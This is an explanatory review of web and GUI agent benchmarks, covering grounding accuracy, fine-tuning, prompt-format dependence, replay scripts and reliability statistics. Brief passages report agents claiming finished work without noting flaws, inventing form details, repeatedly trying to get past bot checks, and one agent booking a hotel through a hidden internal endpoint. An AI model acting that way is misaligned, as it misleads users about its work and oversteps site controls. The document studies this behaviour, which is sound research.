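Even the best models failed about half the tasks. They did best on customs checks, where the task names the website to use. Gemini 3 Pro completed 69.8% of these. No model completed more than 39.1% of the checks on payment channels or 38.7% of those on merchants, which require exploring several unfamiliar sites.

The strongest models generally produced valid actions but failed for other reasons. In one shipping task, Gemini 3 Pro switched to the backup site when the first was blocked, but stopped searching when the backup led to an error page. In a payment task, Qwen3.5-397B reached the right pages but couldn't combine their evidence into a correct answer.

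### Does model size explain the gap?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of the underlying model matters far more on these tasks than specialised training in grounding. Results from the Qwen3-VL family offer some support for this. With the same prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version completed 20.2% of tasks, the 30-billion version 24.2% and the 235-billion version 47.1%.

Across model families, though, size is a poor predictor of task completion. UI-TARS-72B completed none of the tasks, while Qwen3-VL-8B, with about a ninth as many parameters, completed a fifth of them. InternVL3.5-38B, a general model, completed only 2.2%. Qwen3.5-397B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-VL-235B.

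The benchmark also hardly tests visual grounding, because each model clicked by giving an element's number from a list based on the DOM. The results therefore can't show how much visual grounding helps.

A more likely reason for the near-zero scores is that most of the specialised models couldn't use the required action format. The prompt specified a structured answer with five fields: the model's reasoning, a judgement of its last action, a memory, a next goal and a list of actions. Some answers had an empty action list. Others broke off or kept repeating the same action.

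The reasoning in these answers was often sensible. Chen and colleagues describe small models that identified a good next step and then called the wrong tool. One kept calling the slider CAPTCHA solver when the page had no CAPTCHA. Others gave element numbers that didn't exist, or tried to type into a button. After an error message, they tended to make a similar mistake, and three failures in a row ended the run.

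ShowUI-2B and GUI-G1-3B are so small that they might have failed most of these tasks in any format. Small size is a much less convincing explanation for UI-TARS-72B's score of zero. That score is good evidence that the model won't work in this agent software without adaptation, but weak evidence about how well it understands websites.

### BU-30B and the model it came from

BU-30B did far better than the other specialised models and is a cleaner test of fine-tuning. Browser Use, a company that makes software for web agents, trained it from Qwen3-VL-30B. According to Browser Use's *Our First Open-Source LLM*, only 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters are active at a time. RiskWebWorld also includes the original model, which allows a comparison in each domain. The last column gives results for the larger model in the same family, as a rough indication of how much room there was to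 improve.

| Domain | Tasks | Qwen3-VL-30B (%) | BU-30B (%) | Change (points) | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client risk profiles | 245 | 16.7 | 44.1 | +27.4 | 54.3 |
| Content consistency | 108 | 7.4 | 18.5 | +11.1 | 51.8 |
| Product risk profiles | 332 | 27.1 | 36.1 | +9.0 | 46.7 |
| Payment channels | 174 | 23.0 | 27.6 | +4.6 | 36.8 |
| Merchant risk profiles | 194 | 22.7 | 26.3 | +3.6 | 31.0 |
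| Customs | 116 | 56.0 | 56.9 | +0.9 | 60.3 |
| Logistics | 166 | 18.7 | 19.3 | +0.6 | 42.7 |
| Website verification | 178 | 26.4 | 25.3 | −1.1 | 58.4 |
| All | 1,513 | 24.2 | 32.4 | +8.2 | 47.1 |

Fine-tuning helped overall, but very unevenly. Judging from the percentages, BU-30B completed about 124 more tasks than Qwen3-VL-30B, and 67 of those were client risk profiles. On website verification it completed about two fewer, a difference that could easily be chance.

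On customs checks, the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored only four points higher than Qwen3-VL-30B, so there was little to gain. But it led by 24 points on logistics and 32 on website verification, and fine-tuning closed almost none of either gap. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the gains fell where they did. One possible explanation is that BU-30B's training data contained many searches for public information about people and companies, but few shipment searches.

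The agent's prompt follows Browser Use's own design, so the instructions were familiar to BU-30B. Chen and colleagues suspected this had raised its score, so they retested several models with a shorter prompt.

| Model | Full prompt (%) | Short prompt (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.1 | 46.0 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 32.6 | 32.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 24.2 | 21.8 | −2.4 |
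| BU-30B | 32.4 | 15.9 | −16.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

BU-30B scored 8.2 points higher than the original model with the full prompt, but 5.9 points lower with the short one. The websites and tasks were the same both times, so at least part of BU-30B's gain depended on a particular kind of prompt.

The short prompt also cut the answer format from five fields to two, a memory and a list of actions. It left out the separate fields for reasoning and for judging the last action. BU-30B may have depended on the missing instructions, on writing out its reasoning in the usual place, or on both. A test that shortened the instructions but kept all five fields would help separate these explanations.

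### Training inside the environment

Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model this dependent on its prompt. Chen and colleagues also trained two general models with RL inside RiskWebWorld's browser environment, using only the full prompt.

| Model | Full prompt, before (%) | After (%) | Short prompt, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.2 | 36.4 | 17.5 | 32.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 12.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 18.9 |

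Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 16.2 points with the full prompt and 14.8 with the short one, which was not used in training. (Chen and colleagues print the second gain as 13.8, but their scores differ by 14.8.) So almost all of the improvement carried over to the new prompt. The fine-tuned model also did better than BU-30B with either prompt, which is further evidence that size is not the main factor.

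The contrast with BU-30B doesn't prove that RL carries over better than supervised fine-tuning, because the two models also had different starting points and training data. The RL run also included a KL penalty, which may have preserved the model's ability to follow other prompts.

The 640 training tasks weren't in the benchmark, but they came from the same production system at a different time, so the gain carried over to new tasks of a familiar kind. Part of the gain may have come from learning the action format, because training rewarded each correctly formatted action with 0.02 points and deducted 0.02 for each malformed one.

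*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that RL-trained agents generalised well to other tasks in their training environment, including harder ones. They generalised less reliably to new environments, where the required background knowledge, the form of the observations and the available actions were different.

Some evidence suggests that RL can also help on unfamiliar websites. *OpAgent* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 87 websites outside the training data, before and after RL. The trained version scored more than two points higher in most categories, including news, education and finance. Moving to a new website is a smaller change than moving to different agent software, because the kinds of observations and the available actions stay the same.

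### Grounding skills on VenusBench-GD

*VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) directly tests the skill that specialised training is mainly meant to improve. The benchmark has 6,166 instructions in English and Chinese. Of its 2,172 screenshots, 449 show web pages, 723 desktop software and 1,000 mobile apps, and the scores combine all three.

Three of its six tasks are basic. The model has to find an element by its type or text, by its appearance, or by its position relative to something else. The other three are more advanced:

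- **Reasoning:** The model works out the target from information on the screen, such as which ticket has the third-highest price.
- **Function:** The instruction gives a purpose, such as turning on GPS positioning, and the model finds the control for it.
- **Refusal:** The target doesn't exist, and the model has to decline to give a position. For example, the instruction may ask for an icon in the upper right corner when the icon is in the upper left.

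The table gives accuracy for a selection of open-weight models, with the general models above the specialised ones.

| Model | Type or text (%) | Appearance (%) | Position (%) | Reasoning (%) | Function (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.1 | 61.3 | 53.1 | 14.7 | 32.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 24.8 | 47.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76.2 | 86.5 | 77.5 | 30.2 | 61.9 | 25.6 |
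| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.8 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 50.1 | 78.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56.6 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 0.2 |
| GUI-G²-7B | 68.1 | 80.3 | 71.3 | 23.5 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 63.0 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 28.9 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| GTA1-32B | 75.4 | 88.1 | 76.8 | 38.8 | 67.1 | 0.0 |
| Holo1.5-72B | 81.8 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 40.4 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 51.3 |

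Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models now match or beat specialised ones on basic grounding, which is true among the smaller models but not among the highest scorers. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 77.0% on the three basic tasks, while the best 7-billion-parameter specialised model, GUI-G²-7B, averaged 72.0%. The highest average was 85.2%, from the specialised model Holo1.5-72B, while the best general model, Qwen3-VL-30B, averaged 79.1%.

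According to Zhou and colleagues, the general models that did well had trained on a lot of interface data. These models' results suggest that a developer can include such data in broad training and still get a model that is useful for other things. The proprietary general models did far worse, with GPT-4o averaging 6.6% on the basic tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.8%. Some of those failures may come from using the wrong coordinate scale, as a later Gemini model did on PointerBench.

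Specialised models had a clearer lead on reasoning and function. Holo1.5-72B and UI-Venus-Ground-72B beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 9 to 15 points on reasoning and by about 19 on function. The lead was weaker among the small models. Holo1.5-7B beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 4.2 points on reasoning and 7.3 on function, but the smaller general model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 55.4% on function, slightly higher than Holo1.5-7B.

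Many comparisons in the table mix specialised training with differences in size and generation. Comparing UI-TARS-1.5-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B is fairer, because UI-TARS started from that Qwen model. Specialised training added 9.9 points on appearance, 5.6 on function and 3.2 on reasoning. It made almost no difference on position and lowered the score on type or text by 1.6 points. The refusal score fell from 18.1% to 0.2%.

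The same thing happened to many other specialised models. Of the 18 tested, 13 scored zero on all 900 refusal instructions, even though the benchmark's prompt allows a model to answer [−1, −1] when a task is impossible. A model that was just bad at recognising when a target is absent would still refuse occasionally, so a score of exactly zero suggests that these models always give a position, probably because nearly every example in their grounding data had a target to find.

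A general model can also raise its refusal score just by refusing often. GPT-4o may be doing this, since it correctly refused 43.0% of the impossible instructions but found few real targets. Qwen2.5-VL-72B can't be doing this to the same extent, because it found about three-quarters of the basic targets and refused 78.1% of the impossible instructions.

The ranking of the two models depends on whether the refusal instructions are included. Averaged over all the advanced instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 51.8% and Holo1.5-72B scored 34.5%. Without the refusal instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B would score about 38.7% and Holo1.5-72B about 51.6%. Web agents need to be able to refuse because plans are sometimes wrong. If a truck rental site has no filter for automatic trucks and the plan calls for using it, a model that can't refuse will click on something else.

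The benchmark was made by the Ant Group team that developed UI-Venus, the highest-scoring model overall. The team used existing grounding models to remove easy examples and Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write many of the instructions. Both choices could favour some models, but they can't easily explain a score of exactly zero.

### Narrow training data

One explanation for failed transfer is that the training data covers too few websites and situations. The results on Mind2Web's new domains and BU-30B's uneven gains fit this explanation.

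Better evidence comes from changing the data while keeping the model the same. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected training examples for text-based web agents for importance and diversity. With Qwen3-8B, this raised success on WebArena-Lite by 4.8 points, although the training data came from a different collection. Training was also roughly 10 to 12 times faster than standard fine-tuning. If a subset of the data works better on new sites than the full set, much of the rest was probably repetitive or noisy.

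In *VisualAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on 4,482 recorded runs from five environments. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B repaired 27.3% of faulty page styles by editing their code, but completed only 6.7% of tasks on WebArena-Lite and 5.9% on Android. Some of this difference is due to task difficulty, so it helps to compare the scores with those of GPT-4o, which was prompted but not fine-tuned. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 79% of GPT-4o's score on page styles, 37% on WebArena-Lite and 18% on Android.

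The style repairs for training and testing came from the same pool of 1,210 artificially broken pages. On Android, training used tasks from 18 common apps and testing used a separate set of tasks in eight apps. Overly narrow training would explain the smaller gain on Android. Unlike the Android recordings, the style-repair recordings came from a model's own attempts and included trial and error. Liu and colleagues found that examples of recovering from mistakes helped the fine-tuned models on style repairs and in a simulated household.

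Adding variety to the training data doesn't always help. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three related 7-billion-parameter models that locate controls accurately when the instruction names them. Their accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction identified the target by its relation to other elements, and it also fell when the browser zoom was 70%. Fine-tuning on artificially varied examples made the results worse. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so a larger update might have turned out differently.

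VenusBench-GD shows no such collapse, and most models in the table did about as well on position as on type or text. Its instructions may be easier because many name the target as well as its position. For example, a model can find "the user settings icon in the lower-left corner" without working out any spatial relation.

Some grounding skill may carry over from web pages to desktop software. In *WEBSIGHT*, Bhathal and Gupta (2025) fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 22,994 website screenshots and tested it on clicks in macOS. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for an older UI-TARS model with 72 billion parameters. They gave no score for UI-TARS-1.5-7B before the extra training, so the training's contribution is unknown.

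Their complete web agent also needed better planning and better choices of the next step more than it needed better clicking. It failed 16 of 50 live tasks, and in 15 of those it was stuck in a loop until time ran out. Bhathal and Gupta traced five of these loops to planning, seven to choosing the next step and three to carrying out the action.

Training on more websites may never prepare a model for controls that behave in unfamiliar ways. In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried training a model to discover how a control works. In one of their six artificial tasks, the model drags an object into a matching outline. The distance the object moves for a given mouse movement changes between attempts, so the model has to make a small movement, look at the result and adjust.

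After supervised fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 50.0% of the tests across all six tasks. It completed 19.6% when its commands combined moving and clicking, so that it couldn't check the screen in between. Reinforcement learning then raised its success on the dragging task from 41.3% to 92.0%. Half of the dragging tests used shapes that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned more than a set of fixed movements. But it was trained and tested on the same kinds of task, and websites rarely have controls like the ones in those tasks.

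### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case from robotics. After Qwen3-VL-4B was trained only on robot actions, its score on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary visual questions did not prevent the decline.

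A score that low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers, not that it could no longer recognise anything, since guessing would get about half the answers right. Fine-tuning on interface data should usually do less damage than fine-tuning on robot actions, because "click the search button" looks much more like ordinary text than robot actions do.

The evidence for interface models is weaker. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V could supply the airport code for Los Cabos, and suggested that small fine-tuned models tend to lose such knowledge, but they didn't test this. On GUI Knowledge Bench, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored about eight points lower than the model it came from at identifying what a control does. On VenusBench-GD, it was better than that model at finding a control by its function, so its knowledge of controls hadn't simply disappeared.

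*GUI-CIDER* (2026) suggests that heavy interface training can also make a model worse at learning new things. It gave two models increasing amounts of text about how interfaces work, then tested them on mobile tasks. The general model Qwen3-VL-8B kept improving with more text, while the specialised OS-Atlas-Pro-7B did not. *GUI-CIDER* attributes this to damage from earlier interface training, and recommends teaching general knowledge first. The two models differ in other ways, though, so a fairer test would compare one model before and after interface training.

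### Dependence on a prompt or output format

A model may have the skills for a task but fail to answer in the format that the agent software requires. Liu and colleagues found that open models scored 0% in preliminary trials of VisualAgentBench because they could rarely follow its prompt. Their scores after fine-tuning therefore reflect both better decisions and learning to answer in the required format. Language can also be a problem. Bhathal and Gupta fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B partly because it often answered in Chinese.

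The answer format can affect accuracy even when a model produces valid answers. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B unchanged and varied only how the model had to name its target. Its error rate on ordinary pages was highest, at 43%, when it had to give coordinates instead of an element's identifier, number or text.

General models can be just as sensitive. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in November 2026 on 55 desktop tasks from the original OSWorld. They varied the harness, the software that passes screenshots to a model and carries out its actions. One version had separate functions for clicking, dragging and typing, with positions in pixels. Another had a single function for all actions, with positions on a scale from 0 to 999.

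| Model | Separate functions, pixels (mean score) | Single function, 0–999 scale (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 28.9 | 81.6 |

Which model looks far better depends on the harness. With separate functions, Qwen3.8 Flash Next sometimes wrote a coordinate as a list containing one number when the software required a plain number. It scored zero on a task that involved inserting an audio file into a presentation because all three of its attempts at the first click had this error, but it completed the task in the harness with a single function. Repeated format errors ended 20 of its 55 runs with separate functions and only two with the single function.

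Zhao and colleagues tested 126 harnesses. Qwen3.5-397B's mean score ranged from 1.8 to 81.6, so a model can score very low in one condition and still do well in others. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, but its scores still ranged from 58.0 to 94.4.

These results make format the best-supported explanation for the near-zero scores on RiskWebWorld, because they come from changing the format while keeping the model and tasks the same. None of the studies of forgetting in interface models did this. But format can't explain everything, since BU-30B had no trouble using RiskWebWorld's full prompt and still gained almost nothing on logistics or website verification.

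Format errors are also among the easier failures to fix. When Zhao and colleagues set the software to report what was wrong with an invalid answer, the model they tested corrected the vast majority of its errors within the allowed attempts. Supervised fine-tuning also raised mean scores with every type of harness they evaluated.

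## Do the strongest general models still need a separate grounding model?

The leading general models of late 2026 probably don't need a separate grounding model for ordinary controls on ordinary screens. GPT-6.1-Sol gained nothing from GUI-Lens, and in a December test of complete office tasks, several models lost no points to clicking errors. The best score on one benchmark of live consumer websites is still only about 33%, but most of the known causes have little to do with grounding.

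### Office work from screenshots alone

The strongest evidence for the leading models comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The company, which compares AI models, built 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. In each task, the model gets a short brief and files to edit. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and all have a two-hour limit.

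The general model both chooses each action and gives the coordinates for it. It receives screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes, with no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Office for the web, like Google Sheets, draws much of its interface on a canvas.

| Model (maximum effort) | All 52 tasks (%) | Without two line-following tasks (%) | Minutes per task |
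|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 99.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 99.6 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 100 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97 | 99.5 | 1.5 |

(The times are estimates of how long the model takes to write its output, so they leave out the time the browser takes.)

Two tasks that require following a drawn line account for most of the lost points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% over 52 tasks, which means it lost about one task's worth of points. All of that loss came from the two line-following tasks, so it must have earned only about half the credit on them.

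Artificial Analysis also examined why seven models lost points. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. A separate grounding model would not fix these misreadings, because it returns a position and the main model still has to read the number there.

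Differences in the models and the task may explain why these results seem to conflict with PointerBench, where Claude Fable 5 missed about a third of caret positions. PointerBench scores a single answer, whereas an agent in Word can move the caret with the arrow keys, take another screenshot and correct itself.

The models were much worse at detecting their own errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points (87%), they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Repeating a task doesn't reliably help either. For four models, 29% to 54% of losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

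Using the browser also costs more than working on the files with code. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, and one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. The gap was wider on 25 longer banking tasks, where code cost about 80% less for GPT-6.1 Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna. The top models also scored two to three points higher when they could run code but had no browser.

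Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. But Office is an unusually favourable environment for an agent because the menus stay in place, the agent already has access to the files, and no CAPTCHAs interrupt its work.

### Errands on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that most benchmarks leave out, those that require changing something on a live website. Its 153 tasks cover 144 platforms and include buying groceries, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

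A person first completed each task and identified the network request that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, software records its contents and blocks it, so no real orders are placed. Everything before that request happens on the real site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges the run by comparing it with the person's. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's own runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

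| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Cost per task | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | $7.51 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 | $1.02 | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2 | $0.64 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0 | $1.55 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3 | $1.68 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8 | $3.34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | $1.91 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3 | $0.11 | 16 |

There were 68 tasks that no model completed. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 still gave 33% as the best result in *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026). But that article covers the same eight models, so it doesn't show that newer models failed to beat that score.

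Zhang and colleagues read through 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and tagged the causes. Some runs have more than one.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Blocked by a check for automated browsers | 8 |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Looped on a page that kept changing | 3 |
| Made up information for a form | 2 |

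None of these categories covers misplaced clicks. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, the agent put the right two products in the basket, but its run ended when it was halfway through typing the street name in the delivery address. On DoorDash, it chose one box of 20 McNuggets, which didn't match the reference order, then decided that both items in its order were correct and never submitted a valid order.

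Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, so most failures weren't caused by giving up too soon. Many of the extra calls were repeated attempts to get past a bot check or reach a final page.

However, ClawBench is a poor test of visual grounding. The agents ran in software called OpenClaw, and in the published case studies they mostly clicked elements by using references from a text snapshot of the page. An agent that gave the correct reference for a button could therefore rarely miss it.

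In one task, models had to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, but the cells of its time grid did not appear as stable controls, so the models had no reliable references to them. Qwen 3.5 typed in the times and finished. GPT-5.4's reasoning included clicking by coordinates as an option, with the caveat that the software might not support it. The model instead tried about a dozen pieces of JavaScript and stopped without finishing. Gemini 3 Flash added the word "Inner" to an element's reference about 108 times, and the software rejected every attempt. An agent that could click the right cell directly might have completed this task, so better grounding would help on some live sites.

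GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% probably has more to do with the set-up than with its ability to use websites. The model made a median of four tool calls and zero network requests per run, so the recordings of at least half its runs show no page loading. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself.

The scores may also be too generous. The eight models passed 215 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block on the final request, so nearly half of the passes must have come without one. The rules allow this if the agent completes every earlier step and the site then stops it at an accepted point. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, the benchmark's leaderboard, now ranks agents by whether they sent the right kind of final request and separately reports a model's check of the contents. It also adds 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms.

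### High scores on Online-Mind2Web

Agents do far better on Online-Mind2Web, although it also uses live websites. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists four results of 90% or more. In March 2026 Browser Use, whose product leads the list, scored several competing agents with its own judge. Two of them scored lower than their developers had reported.

| Agent | Developer's own figure (%) | Browser Use's judge (%) |
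|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4, native computer use | 93.0 | not listed |
| Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 86 |
| TinyFish | 90.0 | 81 |

OpenAI's 93.0% comes from a different, screenshot-based judge, and Steel.dev warns that it isn't directly comparable with Browser Use's 97.0%. The developers of the other two agents have published all 300 of their runs, so anyone can check them.

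The agents also have different tools. GPT-5.4 used the model's built-in computer control. Browser Use Cloud is a commercial service that combines a model with the company's own browser software, and Agent Browser Protocol is separate software for connecting a model to a browser. The scores measure whole systems, so even the highest score doesn't show how well the underlying model clicks.

Older results from Princeton University's HAL leaderboard show how much a model's score depends on the system it runs in. In *SeeAct*, GPT-5 scored 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web at a total cost of $171, or about 57 cents a task. o3 scored 39.0% for $259 in SeeAct, but 29.0% for $372 in its other entry in HAL's *Online Mind2Web* table. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct and 61% in Browser Use's comparison, where the model used its own computer-control tools. The judges also differed, which may explain part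 of that gap.

Online-Mind2Web tasks mostly involve finding information. Zhang and colleagues classify the benchmark as read-only, so an agent rarely has to create an account, give a delivery address or place an order. This probably explains much of the gap between scores above 90% there and 33% on ClawBench.

Results on WebArena, which uses self-hosted sites, fall in between. 机器之心 puts frontier models at 65% to 75% on a group of older tests that includes WebArena, OSWorld and the recorded Mind2Web. A perfect score on WebArena may not be possible, since the audit of 150 failed runs found that some WebArena runs marked as failures were correct.

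### Using the interface or going around it

A high score shows visual skill only if the agent had to use the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using the screen with agents using the command line (CLI) on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The screen agents could use only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, while the CLI agents could make changes only through commands prepared for each application. Both groups had the same goals and starting files, and the same program checked their results.

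| Model | Screen only (%) | Commands only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2 |

The same model did about twice as well through the screen as through prepared commands, mainly because the commands were incomplete. They could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checking program tested. When Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps, GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The researchers used the checking program to decide what to add, so the 69.3% shows what better commands could achieve but doesn't predict how an agent would score on new software.

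The Chrome tasks are the closest to web use. GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% of them through the screen, while GPT-5.5 completed 35.3% with commands, both before and after the repairs. The percentages fit a set of only 17 tasks, with 15 successes for GPT-5.4 and six for GPT-5.5. Still, GPT-5.4's 88.2% supports the view that its 6.5% on ClawBench did not measure how well it can operate a browser.

GPT-5.4 still failed about two-fifths of all the tasks when working through the screen. In a sample of 80 failures, Zhou and colleagues attributed 61.3% to carrying out the workflow incorrectly and 38.7% to not finding the right control or route. They then rewrote 176 tasks to include the menu paths and the order of steps. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but success rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task, so a lack of written instructions was not the main obstacle. The remaining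 failures came from some mixture of trouble finding controls, keeping track of changes and completing long sequences, which the experiment doesn't separate.

Agents often bypass the graphical interface when they can choose how to complete a task. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives examples from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 used JavaScript to read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent one there directly. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model bought a train ticket in a similar way. Steelman Labs argues that models do this because they can't operate interfaces as people do, and that agents need a separate model to control the mouse and keyboard. The company is developing such a model, so it has an interest in the argument.

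The December office test is evidence against this claim as a general rule. The test removed every shortcut, and the best models still scored 98%. A model may write code simply because code is cheaper, as it was in that test.

The argument is stronger for interfaces that, unlike office software, keep changing while a model works out its next click. Steelman Labs points to WebGames, a set of short browser challenges in which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse, partly because some challenges require quick reactions. But an ordinary grounding model wouldn't help with those challenges, just as it wouldn't help with TravelHub's moving pop-up.

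### A script that never looks at the screen

Some benchmarks don't require an agent to look at the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's actions when it completed a task. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without receiving screenshots.

| Benchmark | Original model (%) | Replay script (%) |
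|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (mobile, 96 tasks) | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld (mobile) | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The original model was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld. None of these is a web benchmark.

The script works because OSWorld and MobileWorld reset each task to the same starting state. If a model completes task i with probability p_i, the chance that at least one of k recorded attempts succeeds is

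1 − (1 − p_i)ᵏ

The script needs only one successful attempt to copy, so its expected score is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all tasks. This measure is called pass@k. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, and a model always completes the first, completes the second half the time and never completes the third. The model's average score is 50%. After three attempts at each task, the script's expected score is (1 + 0.875 + 0)/3, or 62.5%.

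D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to prevent this. It has 15 Android apps whose data, visual theme and opening screen vary between attempts. On DigiWorld, the script could complete only simple tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in one place.

The result means that a high score on a fixed benchmark isn't enough to tell whether a model understands the screen or learned the right sequence of actions in training. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 memorised OSWorld, because the script copied a run in which the model had received the screen and worked out what to do. A recorded sequence is less useful on live websites, which change by themselves. A replay might also work on the office tasks, which start from fixed files, but those tasks were new, so models had less opportunity to learn them beforehand.

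### Success on one run and on ten

A published score often comes from a single attempt at each task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each OSWorld task ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On roughly two tasks in five, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a user who tried once might see either result.

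They also tested three models with three attempts per task.

| Model | Average success (%) | Succeeded all three times (%) | The same, with clearer instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 57.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 38.2 |

Successes here tend to fall on the same tasks, as they did on OSWorld 2.0. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same 70.2% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 35% of them.

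Clearer instructions helped all three models, so part of the variation comes from vague tasks that a model interprets differently each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the scoring program, which probably made them more precise than a real user's. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of three successes from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness from word choice helped two smaller models and made a third worse.

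Small numbers of attempts also make a score look more certain than it is. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives a model that succeeds three times out of three a range from 100% to 100%. D'Oro and colleagues simulated this kind of testing and found that, with three attempts, such intervals contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for a success rate p over n attempts runs between

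[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For three successes out of three it gives 44% to 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's 51 successes in 153 ClawBench tasks it gives 26% to 41%, so its lead over Qwen 3.5, at 26.1%, is less secure than the ranking implies. Even this range treats the tasks as independent, which they aren't if one kind of bot check blocks many of them.

### How far each position reaches

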